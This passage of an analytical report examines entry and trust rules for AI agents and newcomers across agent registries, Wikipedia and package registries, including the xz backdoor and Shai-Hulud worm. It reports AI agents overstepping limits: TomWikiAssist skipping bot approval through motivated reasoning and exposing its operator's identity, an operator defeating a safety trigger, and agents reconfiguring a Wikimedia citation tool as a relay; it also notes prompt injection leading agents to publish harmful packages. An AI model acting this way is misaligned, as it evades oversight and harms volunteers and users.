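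| 3 August 2026 | Jin and colleagues | 26 | 386,665 | 527,270 |
| 1 September 2026 | Shen and colleagues | 16 | 530,266 | 505,567 |

The August figures, 40,591 agents for Base and 29,172 for Ethereum, are lower than those for May. The May study counted every registration event, so the registry service was probably omitting some agents, and the blockchain records are the safer source.

By September, 321,100 addresses had registered agents, but only 21,872 had written any feedback. On BNB Smart Chain, 108 addresses had written 29,626 feedback records, and on Gnosis, a smaller chain, one address had written all the feedback. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that 95% of agents in an earlier sample had no clients. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little activity.

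Shen and colleagues distinguish two ways registrations accumulate. On BNB Smart Chain and Monad, each address registered about 1.2 agents, which they think is consistent with people creating wallets in the hope of free tokens, the motive behind the spam on npm. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each. A limit on registrations per address would stop the pattern on Avalanche but not the one on BNB Smart Chain and Monad.

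They add that neither registration fees nor proof of personhood would work against the second. This seems right about proof of personhood if one person may register many agents. It is less convincing about fees, because an operator who registers 33 agents would pay the fee 33 times.

### Making influence cost more

The simplest repairs Xiong and colleagues recommend change how the registry combines ratings. Each kind of rating would have a fixed unit and range, and the registry would report a median or trimmed average so that one extreme value could not decide the result. The registry would also limit how much one reviewer can contribute, because on Base a single reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

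These changes are worth making, but they don't help much while identities are nearly free. An attacker controls a median by supplying more than half of the ratings. Rated agents on Base average about four ratings each. If all four are honest, an attacker can outvote them with five fake ones for about 1.4 cents in total.

The study therefore also proposes making influence cost more as the value at risk rises. Reviewers could put down a stake and lose it if somebody successfully disputes their feedback, or the registry could give more weight to reviewers who have made larger payments. Shen and colleagues similarly suggest deposits for registering an agent and proof of personhood for leaving feedback.

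Under the deterrence formula, if an attacker could gain the $0.70 that the median paid agent on Base had received, and disputes caught one false review in five, the stake would have to exceed $2.80. That is over a thousand times the present cost, but a business could still afford it.

Honest customers might not pay it, however. The median payment that Shen et al. examined on Base was $0.0012. Somebody who has spent a tenth of a cent on a service has little reason to lock up $2.80 to report that it failed, and even less if the seller can dispute the report. A charge may drive away the honest reviews first, because an attacker expects to profit from a review and an honest customer usually doesn't. Offering customers money for reviews would bring back tea's problem.

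When reviews are weighted by payments, an operator can boost its own agent's rating by paying it through a second wallet. Anduin's ratings are designed to resist this.

Xiong et al. also suggest capping the influence of each group of wallets with a common source of funds, and barring an owner's whole group from rating the owner's agents. This would make manipulation harder for a careless operator, but a careful one could evade both rules by funding each wallet through a different exchange. Thousands of unrelated customers of one exchange, meanwhile, might have to share a single cap. Basing the cap on operator binding would be fairer, but that requires trusted issuers, which agents still lack.

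A code project can already protect itself, because the deployed registry averages ratings only from reviewers the caller lists. The project could list ten maintainers it knows and ignore everyone else, which makes those maintainers its seeds. However, most agents would have no ratings from any of the ten.

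## Approval and trial: Wikipedia's rules for bots

English Wikipedia approves automated programs, which it calls bots, one task at a time, without stakes or vouch lists. An operator describes a task, volunteers watch the bot do a small part of it, and a committee decides whether the bot may do the rest.

### One bot, one task

Wikipedia's bot policy, in its 2024 text, sets a higher standard for bots than for people because bots can edit much faster, get less scrutiny per edit and can cause severe disruption if they malfunction. Bots still needed disclosure and approval in October 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*. The process works like this:

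1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot, usually with a name ending in "Bot", and identifies their own account on its user page.
2. The operator files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do, with links to discussions showing that other editors want it done.
3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of technically skilled volunteers, usually authorises a short trial. The operator reviews the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
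4. Other editors comment on the results, and the group approves or declines the task.
5. A bureaucrat, an editor with the power to assign certain rights, gives the account a bot flag. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes.

A bot must complete its trial before it gets the bot flag, because the flag makes its edits less visible. A completely new task usually needs a new request. The Bot Approvals Group can revoke an approval that an operator abuses, and any administrator may block a bot that runs without approval. Approval also lapses if both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years.

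The second account in step 1 is a simple form of operator binding. It links the bot to an established account instead of a legal name, so operators can keep their pseudonyms. Operators must answer questions about the bot themselves and may not do so from the bot's account.

A short trial catches frequent errors better than rare ones. A bot that gets 5% of its edits wrong has an 8% chance of completing 50 trial edits without a mistake, but a bot that gets 2% wrong has a 36% chance. If approved, the second bot would make 24 mistakes an hour at the usual limit of 20 edits a minute.

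A trial of an ordinary bot also helps predict how it will behave a year later, because its code stays much the same. An AI agent's operator, however, can change the model the day after approval. The policy lets operators make small changes without much discussion, which suits bug fixes, but it doesn't specify whether switching to a new model counts as a small change.

Most of the work a language model could do on Wikipedia would not be approved. The bot policy rules out unsupervised changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling and grammar, because nobody can foresee every case in which the "error" was intentional. The community can make exceptions if it accepts a certain error rate, as it does for bots that undo vandalism. An agent could therefore get approval for a narrow, mechanical job, but would be unlikely to get it for improving articles as it sees fit.

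### Who chooses the approvers

The Bot Approvals Group began in March 2006 with seven members, who mostly added others through nominations on the group's own discussion page. Critics thought the wider community had too little say. In May 2007 an editor called Durin proposed abolishing the group, arguing that it had built a large, self-sustaining bureaucracy. The group survived, with a suggestion that it reform.

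Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group opened its membership on a trial basis. According to The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations*, anyone could join if they had programming experience, had written or run bots, and understood the bot policy and the group's role. The trial ended in February 2008, after a self-nominated member speedily approved a bot that did not follow the policy.

One bad approval is weak evidence against open membership, since elected members make mistakes too. But the episode shows the risk of combining open membership with speedy approval. Speedy approval, as the policy now defines it, skips the trial, so the only safeguard left is the judgement of the member who grants it. Under open membership, nobody else had assessed that judgement, so an attacker could have joined the group and approved a harmful bot.

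Editors had trouble finding a better way to choose members. In April 2008 they moved the nominations to the page where the community elects administrators, and existing members began standing for reconfirmation there. Nearly 90% of those who commented in a straw poll opposed using that page. By then the group had 28 members, half of them active. The 2024 policy says that the community approves members, which gives more people a say than either earlier arrangement did.

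### What an account gains by waiting

Human editors need no approval. According to Wikipedia's page on user access levels, anyone can edit most pages without logging in, and accounts gain further rights automatically as they age and accumulate edits. The page counts in the table date from May 2025.

| Status | Requirement | What it adds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoconfirmed | 4 days and 10 edits | Creating and moving articles, editing about 64,800 semi-protected pages | Software |
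| Extended confirmed | 30 days and 500 edits | Editing about 11,400 more strictly protected pages | Software |
| Bot | An approved task | Fewer technical limits, less visible edits | Approvals group and a bureaucrat |
| Administrator | Experience and good standing | Many advanced powers, such as blocking accounts | Other editors |

An undisclosed agent could reach the first two levels without any person deciding to trust it. It could publish new articles after four days, and after thirty it could edit pages on disputes such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, which Wikipedia restricts because so many people try to manipulate them.

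An account would have to make about 17 edits a day to reach the 500 needed for extended confirmed status in the minimum 30 days. The median account that reaches this status takes about a year, so the edit requirement is the main obstacle for people. An agent working at a bot's usual top speed could make 500 edits in 25 minutes, so only the 30-day requirement would slow it down.

In *Extended confirmed definition* (2025), a public discussion of the threshold for extended confirmed status, an editor called WhatamIdoing proposed raising the wait to 90 days. More than a third of accounts that reached the status in their first month were later blocked, compared with about 13% of all extended confirmed accounts. Many of the accounts that qualified that quickly belonged to banned users who had come back under new names. The longer wait would have delayed few honest editors, since about 90% of them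 took longer than 90 days.

Opponents replied that someone willing to wait one month would probably wait three. They also pointed out that Wikipedia keeps the technical data investigators use to connect accounts, such as internet addresses, for only 90 days, so a longer wait could outlast the evidence that exposes a returning user. Others suggested requiring 1,000 edits instead, but about a third of the people who reach 500 never reach 1,000, while an automated script only has to run longer.

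The edits help against agents only because each one gives a reviewer a chance to notice something odd. If every edit carries an independent 1-in-200 chance of exposing the agent, the agent has an 8% chance of making 500 edits undetected. If the chance of exposure is 1 in 1,000, that rises to 61%. Better models are less likely to be exposed, so the same threshold gives less protection each year.

Editors debated the thresholds again in the summer of 2026. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that the discussion drew 74 people and closed on 4 August with one change, to count days from an account's first edit rather than its creation. An operator would then gain nothing by registering a hundred accounts and leaving them idle, but making one harmless edit with each would start the count.

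### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It created several, including "Constitutional AI", "Scalable Oversight" and "Long Bets". The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* judged "Long Bets" competent enough to pass a casual check but not an expert one. On 6 March, volunteers who review new articles flagged the writing as machine-made. ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026) identifies SecretSpectre as the editor who first noticed it.

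When asked, the account replied that it was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude and had not applied for bot approval. It also added a notice to its user page. One editor posted a string of characters known to trigger safety features in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. The administrator Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

Some days later Lebleu asked on the account's discussion page what its purpose had been, and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. The agent answered at length and gave its operator's full name, although Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing editors' real identities. An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The editor later searched the agent's public code and found signs that the operator had changed it between the two attempts.

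The agent then posted a complaint under the heading "Conduct concerns". It accused the editor of incivility for using the insult "clanker", and called the string harassment and the questions about its operator a personal attack on a private individual. It could not file a formal complaint while blocked, so it asked an uninvolved editor to do so. An administrator also removed the agent's access to the discussion page.

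The argument continued on the agent's blog, where *The Interrogation* (2026), signed "tom", accepts the block as fair but objects that editors asked about the agent instead of its edits. A second post, *What the CrabbyRathbun Post Missed* (2026), is more useful for designing entry rules. It says the agent knew about the approval requirement, found the process slow, and continued from an ordinary user account, reasoning that the requirement applied only to bot accounts. The post calls this motivated reasoning. A language model's later explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of what caused it, but the agent did have an incentive to skip approval, because applying takes time and may fail, while an ordinary account works immediately.

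The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling company Covexent. He had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. According to ForkLog's summary of an interview with 404 Media, a technology news site, he stopped watching closely after the first few edits and found some of the articles rather strange. He accepted that editors might want to block the agent but thought they had gone too far, especially by trying to identify him. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) reports that he also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the affair, so the protest was not entirely the agent's idea.

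According to the second blog post, Jacobs believes Wikipedia should judge an account by the quality of its edits. That principle is reasonable when the contributor has already done some checking, but here the operator had mostly stopped checking and left the job to volunteers who had not agreed to it. Lebleu told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an agent can run all day and cause disruption on a scale no human editor could match.

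Following the bot policy would have settled most of the dispute in advance. A request would have identified the operator's account and stated the task before the agent edited any article, and the questions would have gone to Jacobs. The group would probably have declined the request, because a trial cannot test a task like "write about whatever seems interesting".

### Agents that don't introduce themselves

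On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, an account named HermeneuticMind that had added AI-written text to a range of articles and ignored warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections and make its origin hard to trace. The account never disclosed what it was. When challenged, it stopped editing, and administrators blocked it. Nobody has proved that it was an agent rather than a person pasting in a chatbot's output.

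Lebleu considered Wikipedia lucky that TomWikiAssist had been open about itself, since other agents have good reason to hide when disclosure leads to a block. Both cases ended with a blocked account, and Jacobs also lost his anonymity because of the openness.

Both accounts had been noticed because of how they wrote. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, found a larger case only by searching its records, which it did in October 2026 after reading reports of OpenAI's agents misusing other websites. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, reports that the foundation found test edits in sandboxes, the practice areas that readers don't see, along with changes to a citation tool's configuration. It believes the agents meant to use the tool as a relay for fetching data from other sites.

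The foundation found no stolen data and no sign that the agents had used its sites to coordinate. A handful of sandbox tests would not have required approval under the 2024 policy, though the changes to the citation tool would have. Tracing the agents' activity took the foundation considerable effort, even though they came from one of the largest AI companies. A small operator using proxies would be harder to find. The foundation has asked that AI companies at least make their agents easy for non-profit sites to identify.

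### The rule on AI-written text

Wikipedia also regulates what goes into articles, whoever submits it. Under a guideline quoted by Willison (2025), from 24 November 2025 editors were not supposed to use language models to create new articles from scratch, but the guideline did not cover additions to existing articles. A broader rule replaced it on 20 March 2026, two weeks after volunteers flagged TomWikiAssist. Gizmodo reports that the new rule bans using language models to write or rewrite article text.

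The ban has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest corrections to their own writing and adopt them after checking, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to help with translation. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI Generated Content* and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) both put the vote at 40 to 2, while some accounts give 44 to 2. Adair mentions only "more than 40" participants, which fits either count.

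The rule applies to people as well as agents, so a person who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph also breaks it. An agent that only repairs broken links doesn't break the rule, but it still needs approval as a bot. Together, the two rules come close to banning agents that write. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, defended this position in June, telling the news agency AFP that newer models invent fewer facts but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

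Enforcement has since become faster. In August editors extended speedy deletion, which lets administrators remove a page without the usual discussion, to "unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added technical signs for recognising them. Czarking0 and colleagues note that the decision did not settle how this applies to code. The ban on AI-written text was still in place on 22 October, when IBTimes UK interviewed Lebleu for *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) about the text that was still getting through. None of these changes gave AI agents a separate way to apply to contribute.

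### What strictness costs newcomers

Bot approval has an advantage over most entry rules in this field because it places no burden on ordinary human newcomers. arXiv's endorsement rule, by comparison, burdens every first-time author in order to stop some. Wikipedia's version works only while people can tell bots and humans apart. Once they can't, people looking for hidden agents have to scrutinize new accounts in general.

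The number of active editors on English Wikipedia began to fall in 2007. Aaron Halfaker and three colleagues investigated the cause in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013). They had people rate the early edits of a sample of newcomers, and found that the share who meant well had held roughly steady while the share who stayed had dropped. Experienced editors were undoing more of the well-meant work, increasingly with software built to catch vandalism quickly. Newcomers whose edits were undone were less likely to return, so the methods the community had adopted to cope with its growth helped to end that growth.

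This was an observational study of one site, and newcomers whose work gets rejected may differ from other newcomers in ways that raters miss. But later research supports its main finding. In 2018, Nathan TeBlunthuis, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill repeated as many of its tests as they could on hundreds of wikis hosted by the company Wikia and got similar results.

*The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2021) compared activity on 136 wikis before and after each began requiring contributors to log in. The requirement stopped much of the low-quality editing, but most of the contributions it deterred were of higher quality, and even registered users contributed less. Creating an account takes only a minute or two, so a rule that requires newcomers to find someone to vouch for them could easily deter more of them.

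Searching for undisclosed agents could repeat the pattern. Suppose 980 people and 20 undisclosed agents open accounts in a month. If patrollers recognise 80% of the agents and wrongly suspect only 3% of the people, they will challenge 16 agents and 29 people. Most of those challenged would be newcomers who had done nothing wrong, and some would leave. Deleting only "unambiguous" cases limits false accusations, but it also spares any agent whose operator has removed the obvious signs.

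## Package registries and the limits of trusted accounts

A bad release on a package registry can run on thousands of computers before anyone notices, whereas a bad Wikipedia edit affects one page until someone undoes it. Registries that supply ready-made packages include npm for JavaScript, the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python, and Maven Central, mainly for Java. Debian maintains a similar archive for its version of Linux.

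Packages depend on other packages, so a programmer who chooses one often installs many. Suppose an application uses 20 packages, each of those needs 5 more, and each of those 5 needs another 2. If none overlap, the application relies on 320 packages. If each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a malicious release in a given year, the application has about a 3% chance of exposure to at least one. Installation tools often fetch the newest compatible version automatically, so a bad release can spread without anyone choosing it.

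AI agents now install some packages. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) relays figures from Bloom Security, which sells protection against such attacks. Bloom says agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer in a large company, and that the number can approach 350 on a developer's machine.

### Who may publish

npm's terms of use (2022) require little more of a new user than a valid email address and a minimum age of 13. To publish, the user also needs either two-factor authentication (2FA), which adds a second proof of identity such as a security key, or an access token that bypasses 2FA. A token is a long code that lets a program act for an account. PyPI's *Terms of Service* (2025) requires an email address and a username but not a real name. PyPI has required 2FA since January 2024 and now rejects disposable email addresses.

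PyPI receives too many files for people to review them all. In 2025 it received more than 3.9 million new files and 130,000 new projects (PyPI, 2025). That is about 10,700 files a day, which would take 178 hours to review at one minute each. PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, and gets help from volunteers and outside reporters. Open publishing also let the tea spam onto npm.

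Maven Central adds a check on names. To use the name com.example, a publisher must add a code from Sonatype, the company that runs the registry, to the DNS records of example.com. This prevents a stranger from publishing as com.google, but anyone can still buy a similar-looking domain for a few dollars. A user who logs in through GitHub automatically gets a name based on their GitHub username, according to sbt's *Publishing to the Central Repo*. Publishers must also sign their files with a PGP key, as Apache Maven's *Guide to uploading artifacts to the Central Repository* explains.

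Debian is much stricter. Newcomers start by preparing packages that an existing developer, called a sponsor, reviews and uploads for them. To become a full developer, they need signatures on their PGP key, an advocate from within the project, and a favourable assessment of their skills and knowledge of Debian's rules. An intermediate status allows people to upload only particular packages, while a full developer can upload almost any package.

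| Registry | Position on the scale | What it verifies about a publisher |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Open | Control of an account, and optionally the origin of a build |
| PyPI | Open | Control of an account, and optionally the origin of a build |
| Maven Central | Open to anyone who controls a suitable name | Control of a name and a signing key |
| Debian | Sponsored | A person's identity and past work |

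### What a verified build tells users

The optional check in the first two rows is called trusted publishing. It replaces a stored token with evidence of where a release came from. In npm's version, it works like this:

1. A maintainer tells npm which code repository may publish the package, and which workflow, an automated build procedure in that repository.
2. When the workflow runs, the code host gives it a short-lived signed token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
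3. npm accepts the release if the token matches the maintainer's settings.
4. If the code and the package are both public, npm also publishes a signed record of where and how the workflow built the package.

PyPI offers a similar system. More than 20% of the files it received in 2025 came through trusted publishing, and 17% had a signed record called an attestation.

The name "trusted publishing" is easy to misread. Woodruff explains in *You shouldn't trust trusted publishing* that "trust" refers only to the link between a build system and a package, and that the method cannot show whether a package is safe. An attacker can publish malware from their own repository with a valid record. PyPI's documentation leaves users to decide whether to trust the repository named in the record. One approach is to trust the first repository seen for a package and investigate if a later release comes from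 a different one.

The link can also be faulty. Bloom found that npm identified repositories by name instead of by their permanent number, and a name can pass to somebody else. According to Adebayo, this fault exposed more than 1,500 packages with over 10 million downloads between them, and GitHub, which runs npm, fixed it on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it. Vouch's lists of GitHub usernames have the same weakness, because a username can also pass to somebody else.

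### The xz backdoor

xz is a compression tool that comes with most Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, unpaid and largely alone. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small patch to the project's mailing list, and more useful patches followed.

In April 2022, other accounts with no known history began complaining on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and should share control. Collin replied in June that he had long-term mental health problems, that xz was a hobby project, and that Jia Tan might take on a larger role. Jia Tan was merging changes directly by the end of the year and published a release in March 2023.

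In February 2024 Jia Tan added hidden code to the repository in files that looked like test data. The script that activated the code was in the release archive that Linux distributions download, but not in the public repository, where other developers would have been more likely to see it. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would let the holder of a particular private key run commands on a server through its remote login program. Jia Tan and at least one other account then urged distributions to adopt the new version.

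Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident while investigating why logins to a test machine took half a second longer than usual. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the first infected release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but not the stable versions that most servers run.

Nobody has established who operated the Jia Tan account or proved that the same operator ran the accounts that pressured Collin. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) also treats the pressure as part of how the attackers gained trust.

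### Vouching rules that would have admitted Jia Tan

Collin had good evidence for his decision. He had read Jia Tan's code for more than a year, which is more than most people who vouch for someone do. The account would also have passed a vouch list that requires one insider's approval, an invitation tree, ERC-8107's chain of vouches, or an endorsement rule like arXiv's. It would have qualified for GitHub's exemption for people with merged pull requests. Jia Tan also started roughly the way Godot requires newcomers to start, with small fixes.

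Algorithms such as Advogato's and SybilLimit's restrict how many fake identities get in, but this attacker needed only one. Requiring a stake would probably have deterred Collin, an unpaid volunteer, before it deterred someone willing to spend more than two years on the attack.

Identity checks would have been a larger obstacle. To get the two PGP signatures that the Linux kernel requires, Jia Tan would probably have needed forged documents or a hired stand-in, and either carries a risk of exposure. Proof of personhood might also have helped, because if one person did run the several accounts that pressed Collin, he would have heard complaints from only one.

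Debian's entry process did not stop the backdoor because it covers only the people who package software for the distribution. Jia Tan only had to control the original project, and an honest packager then added the backdoored release to Debian. The backdoor did not reach Debian's stable version because new packages first spend a period in its test versions.

The attack took 28 months from the first patch to the first infected release. An operator with many agents could put the same effort into dozens of projects at once.

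### The Shai-Hulud worm

In September 2025 a self-replicating program called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, infecting hundreds of packages through their maintainers' accounts. The packages had millions of downloads in total. ReversingLabs, a security company, reported the program to GitHub on 14 September.

Malware of this kind runs when a programmer installs an infected package, as GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) explains. It searches the computer for tokens. If it finds one for npm, it can publish infected versions of the programmer's packages, and people who install those become the next victims. Shai-Hulud also stole credentials for other services. According to SecurityWeek, GitHub said the malware could have caused "an endless stream of attacks" without a quick response.

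Suppose 40 other maintainers install an infected release before npm removes it, and the worm finds a usable token on 5% of their computers. Each victim leads to two more, and the outbreak grows. If only 1% of the computers hold such a token, each victim leads to 0.4 more, and the outbreak dies out after about 1.7 victims for each initial one, including that initial victim. A registry can therefore stop a worm without preventing every theft.

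There may be little time to respond to an attack. In the later Mini Shai-Hulud attack, an attacker used one stolen token to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in 22 minutes, according to Akeyless, which sells protection for such credentials.

### Deceptive maintainers and stolen accounts

*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* points out that the malicious releases in both the xz and Shai-Hulud attacks came from accounts that people already trusted. The two failures call for different responses, however. Collin misjudged Jia Tan, who had gained trust dishonestly. Shai-Hulud's victims were trustworthy but lost control of their accounts.

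After an attack like the one on xz, a project should remove the account permanently and re-examine everything it contributed. After an attack like Shai-Hulud, the owner needs the account back with new credentials. Denouncing the owner would punish a victim, and penalising whoever vouched for them would be equally pointless. Stakes don't deter account thieves either, because the deposit at risk belongs to the owner.

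An attacker may not need to steal an account from its owner. Two popular Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, used a security scanner called Trivy in their build workflows and referred to it by a label whose contents could change. Attackers compromised both packages through that reference in March 2026, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). Hidden instructions in a file could also lead an AI agent that reads it to publish a harmful package, even if the agent's operator is honest and its credentials are safe.

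### Controls after admission

Vouching cannot rule out either failure, so registries increasingly restrict what an admitted account can do. The controls in the table work better against account thieves than against deceptive maintainers.

| Control | Against a maintainer like Jia Tan | Against a thief with a stolen token |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with few permissions | Little effect | Limits what the thief can do |
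| Approval by any maintainer | The attacker approves the release | The thief also needs the second factor |
| Approval by a different maintainer | Works if that person finds the hidden code | Works if that person notices the unexpected release |
| Three-day delay | Too short for xz | Works if someone detects the malware in time |
| Signed build record | Can expose files that did not come from the public code | Can reveal that a release bypassed the usual workflow |
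| Withdrawal | Limits damage after discovery | Limits damage after discovery |

npm has narrowed permissions in several steps. As GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains, tokens that bypass 2FA can no longer add maintainers, create more tokens or change who may publish. Until then, a thief with one leaked token could take over the whole account. npm also makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code, according to InfoQ (2026). Since October, permission to use trusted publishing expires if a maintainer sets it up and does not publish with it within 48 hours, as described by Smith (2026), in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*.

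Staged publishing, generally available since May 2026, is the closest npm comes to having a second approver. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes how an automated workflow uploads a release to a queue, where a maintainer must approve it with 2FA before anyone can install it. Any maintainer with permission to publish can approve, so a package with one maintainer still depends on one person, and a malicious maintainer like Jia Tan could approve an infected release.

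Approval can also become a formality. npm's documentation describes a feature, still rolling out, that lets a maintainer approve up to 100 packages with a single 2FA check. A thief who had staged Mini Shai-Hulud's 639 versions would have needed at least seven such approvals from a maintainer. That is a strong barrier if the maintainer looks at the list, but inspecting 100 packages for one minute each takes 100 minutes, and the maintainer can approve them all in a second without inspecting any.

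Delays give scanners and researchers time to find malware. Since July, npm has scanned new packages before release, and the scan typically takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now waits three days by default before proposing a new version, except for security fixes, SecurityWeek reports. Companies can use npm's new firewall to block packages that are too recent or lack a build record, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026).

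A three-day wait before installing would have prevented much of a fast-moving worm's spread, but not the xz backdoor, which went undetected for 34 days. Delays also rely on somebody checking the package during the wait, since malware that the scanners miss will still be there afterward if everyone delays.

Attackers could have avoided such delays on PyPI by adding a malicious file to an old release that users already considered safe. PyPI stopped this in July by refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old. It knew of no such attack, and its data suggested that the change would disrupt few people, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for the newest version of Python to a release that old.

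Signed build records would have made the xz attack harder, because the script that activated the backdoor was not in the public repository and a build made entirely from that repository would not have included it. However, Jia Tan controlled the repository and could have put the script there, at a greater risk of discovery. Even then, someone reading the code might have taken it for a mistake. Hamer and colleagues describe a meeting of US government agencies where participants pointed out that an attacker can copy a textbook example of a known coding error and later call it an accident.

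When these measures fail, the registry has to withdraw the release. PyPI handled 66% of malware reports in 2025 within four hours and 92% within a day, measured from when the malware was reported rather than when it was published. Users can also block the kind of code Shai-Hulud relied on, which runs during installation. Version 12 of npm's installation tool, released in July 2026, no longer runs packages' installation scripts unless the user allows them, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced.

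### Agents as publishers

The terms of both PyPI and GitHub require a human to create each account. PyPI allows separate accounts for machines only if the accounts predate newer features such as upload tokens. An agent can still publish to PyPI with a token from a person's account, and that person is responsible for whatever it uploads. This is a weak form of operator binding because PyPI may not know the person's name.

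npm's terms date from 2022 and do not mention AI agents. They make account holders responsible for all activity until they report a problem, whether or not they authorised it. They also prohibit the sale of usernames and package names, whereas ERC-8004 lets an agent's identity and reputation change hands. The ban is hard to enforce against someone who quietly sells a password.

The changes to npm's tokens will probably affect agents more than its terms do. According to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026), npm plans to stop allowing tokens that bypass 2FA to publish directly, starting in January 2027. An agent with such a token will be able to prepare a release, but a maintainer will have to approve it. The new stage-only tokens already work this way, but they still let a program change which version users get by default, so an attacker could steer people to an old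 version with a known flaw.

GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends limiting trusted publishing workflows to staging, but maintainers can let them publish directly. An agent that can start a workflow with direct publishing can release a package without anyone's approval. PyPI advises maintainers to guard access to these workflows as carefully as they would a token.

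Even where npm requires approval, 2FA shows only that someone or something has the second factor. An operator who gives an agent access to that factor has automated the approval too.

### Agent skills

Agents also install packages made for them, such as skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a particular task, often with scripts. The agent follows the instructions with its user's permissions, so a malicious skill can read files or run commands much as a malicious npm package can.

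Most skills spread without any admission process. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) studied skills in public GitHub repositories, where anyone with an account can publish one and others copy it. Within ten months of the format's appearance, 259,596 repositories held about 1.6 million distinct skills. The skills had no common registry, and copies had no version numbers or reliable record of where they came from.

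Without those links, withdrawing a bad skill is difficult. Only 20.9% of copies picked up a later change to their source, compared with 47% to 84% for security fixes to copied code files in an earlier study. One skill, a set of web design guidelines, reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copying. At that 20.9% rate, a correction to the original would reach about 200 of them.

Seddik recommends that platforms distribute references to specific versions instead of copies. This would make corrections easier to deliver, but it could also help an attacker. If someone took over a popular skill today, most existing copies would not change. But if agents automatically followed the newest version, the attacker could reach all of them, as on npm. Users would be safer if their agents stayed on one version until somebody had checked the next.

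With so many skills, reviewers have to choose where to look first. Seddik used data up to 1 April 2026 to rank repositories by how likely others were to copy from them, then tested the ranking on later data. Checking the top 100 and removing their high-risk skills would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of such skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most GitHub stars, which people can buy.

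"High-risk" here describes what a skill can do, such as run bundled programs, and many high-risk skills are harmless. Any list of known sources is of limited use, because about half of the later high-risk adoptions involved new skills. Reviewers have some time, though, since a new skill typically takes weeks to reach most of the repositories that will adopt it.

Some directories add information that might help users choose a skill. skills.sh's *NPM Trusted Publishing* (2026) lists the skill's repository, 18 installations, 123 stars and the date the directory first recorded it. None of this identifies the publisher or shows that anyone vouched for them. The directory also displays outside audits, such as Gen Agent Trust Hub's *npm-trusted-publishing* (2026), which rated a skill of that name "SAFE" on 15 March. The rating covers the files as they were that day, and the repository's owner can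 change them at any time.

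## When the vouchers are automated

Registries use scanners and approval queues to check what admitted members publish. Programs can also automate the earlier step of admitting members. A program can apply people's vouches, as Vouch does when it looks up a username in a project's list. It can score an account's past activity and admit every account above a threshold. Or an AI agent can examine another agent and vouch for it.

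Automating the vouchers mainly changes who decides whether to admit a newcomer. A person is responsible for each entry in a Vouch list and can explain or withdraw it. With a score, people choose the formula in advance and nobody considers the individual newcomer. GitHub's exemption for users with enough merged pull requests works like this, and so does Wikipedia's extended confirmed status. An agent that vouches considers each newcomer, but one agent may judge thousands of them, so a flaw in its judgement affects them all.

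### Vouchbook and Joy

Vouchbook, the index that turns public Vouch files into reputation scores, appeared in February 2026. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by rosslazer, explains that a vouch from a project with many stars counts for more than one from a project with none. The stated next step was to let Vouch's own check read these scores and approve contributors automatically. A maintainer who vouches for somebody in one project would then help admit that person to others, without anyone in those projects making a decision.

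The commenter chabad360 objected that a small contribution to a large project would earn a much higher score than the same work for a small one. If the weights rose in proportion to stars, one corrected typo in a project with 50,000 stars would outweigh a hundred bug fixes in projects with 300 stars each. Contributors who wanted automatic approval would have reason to avoid small projects, which often need help most.

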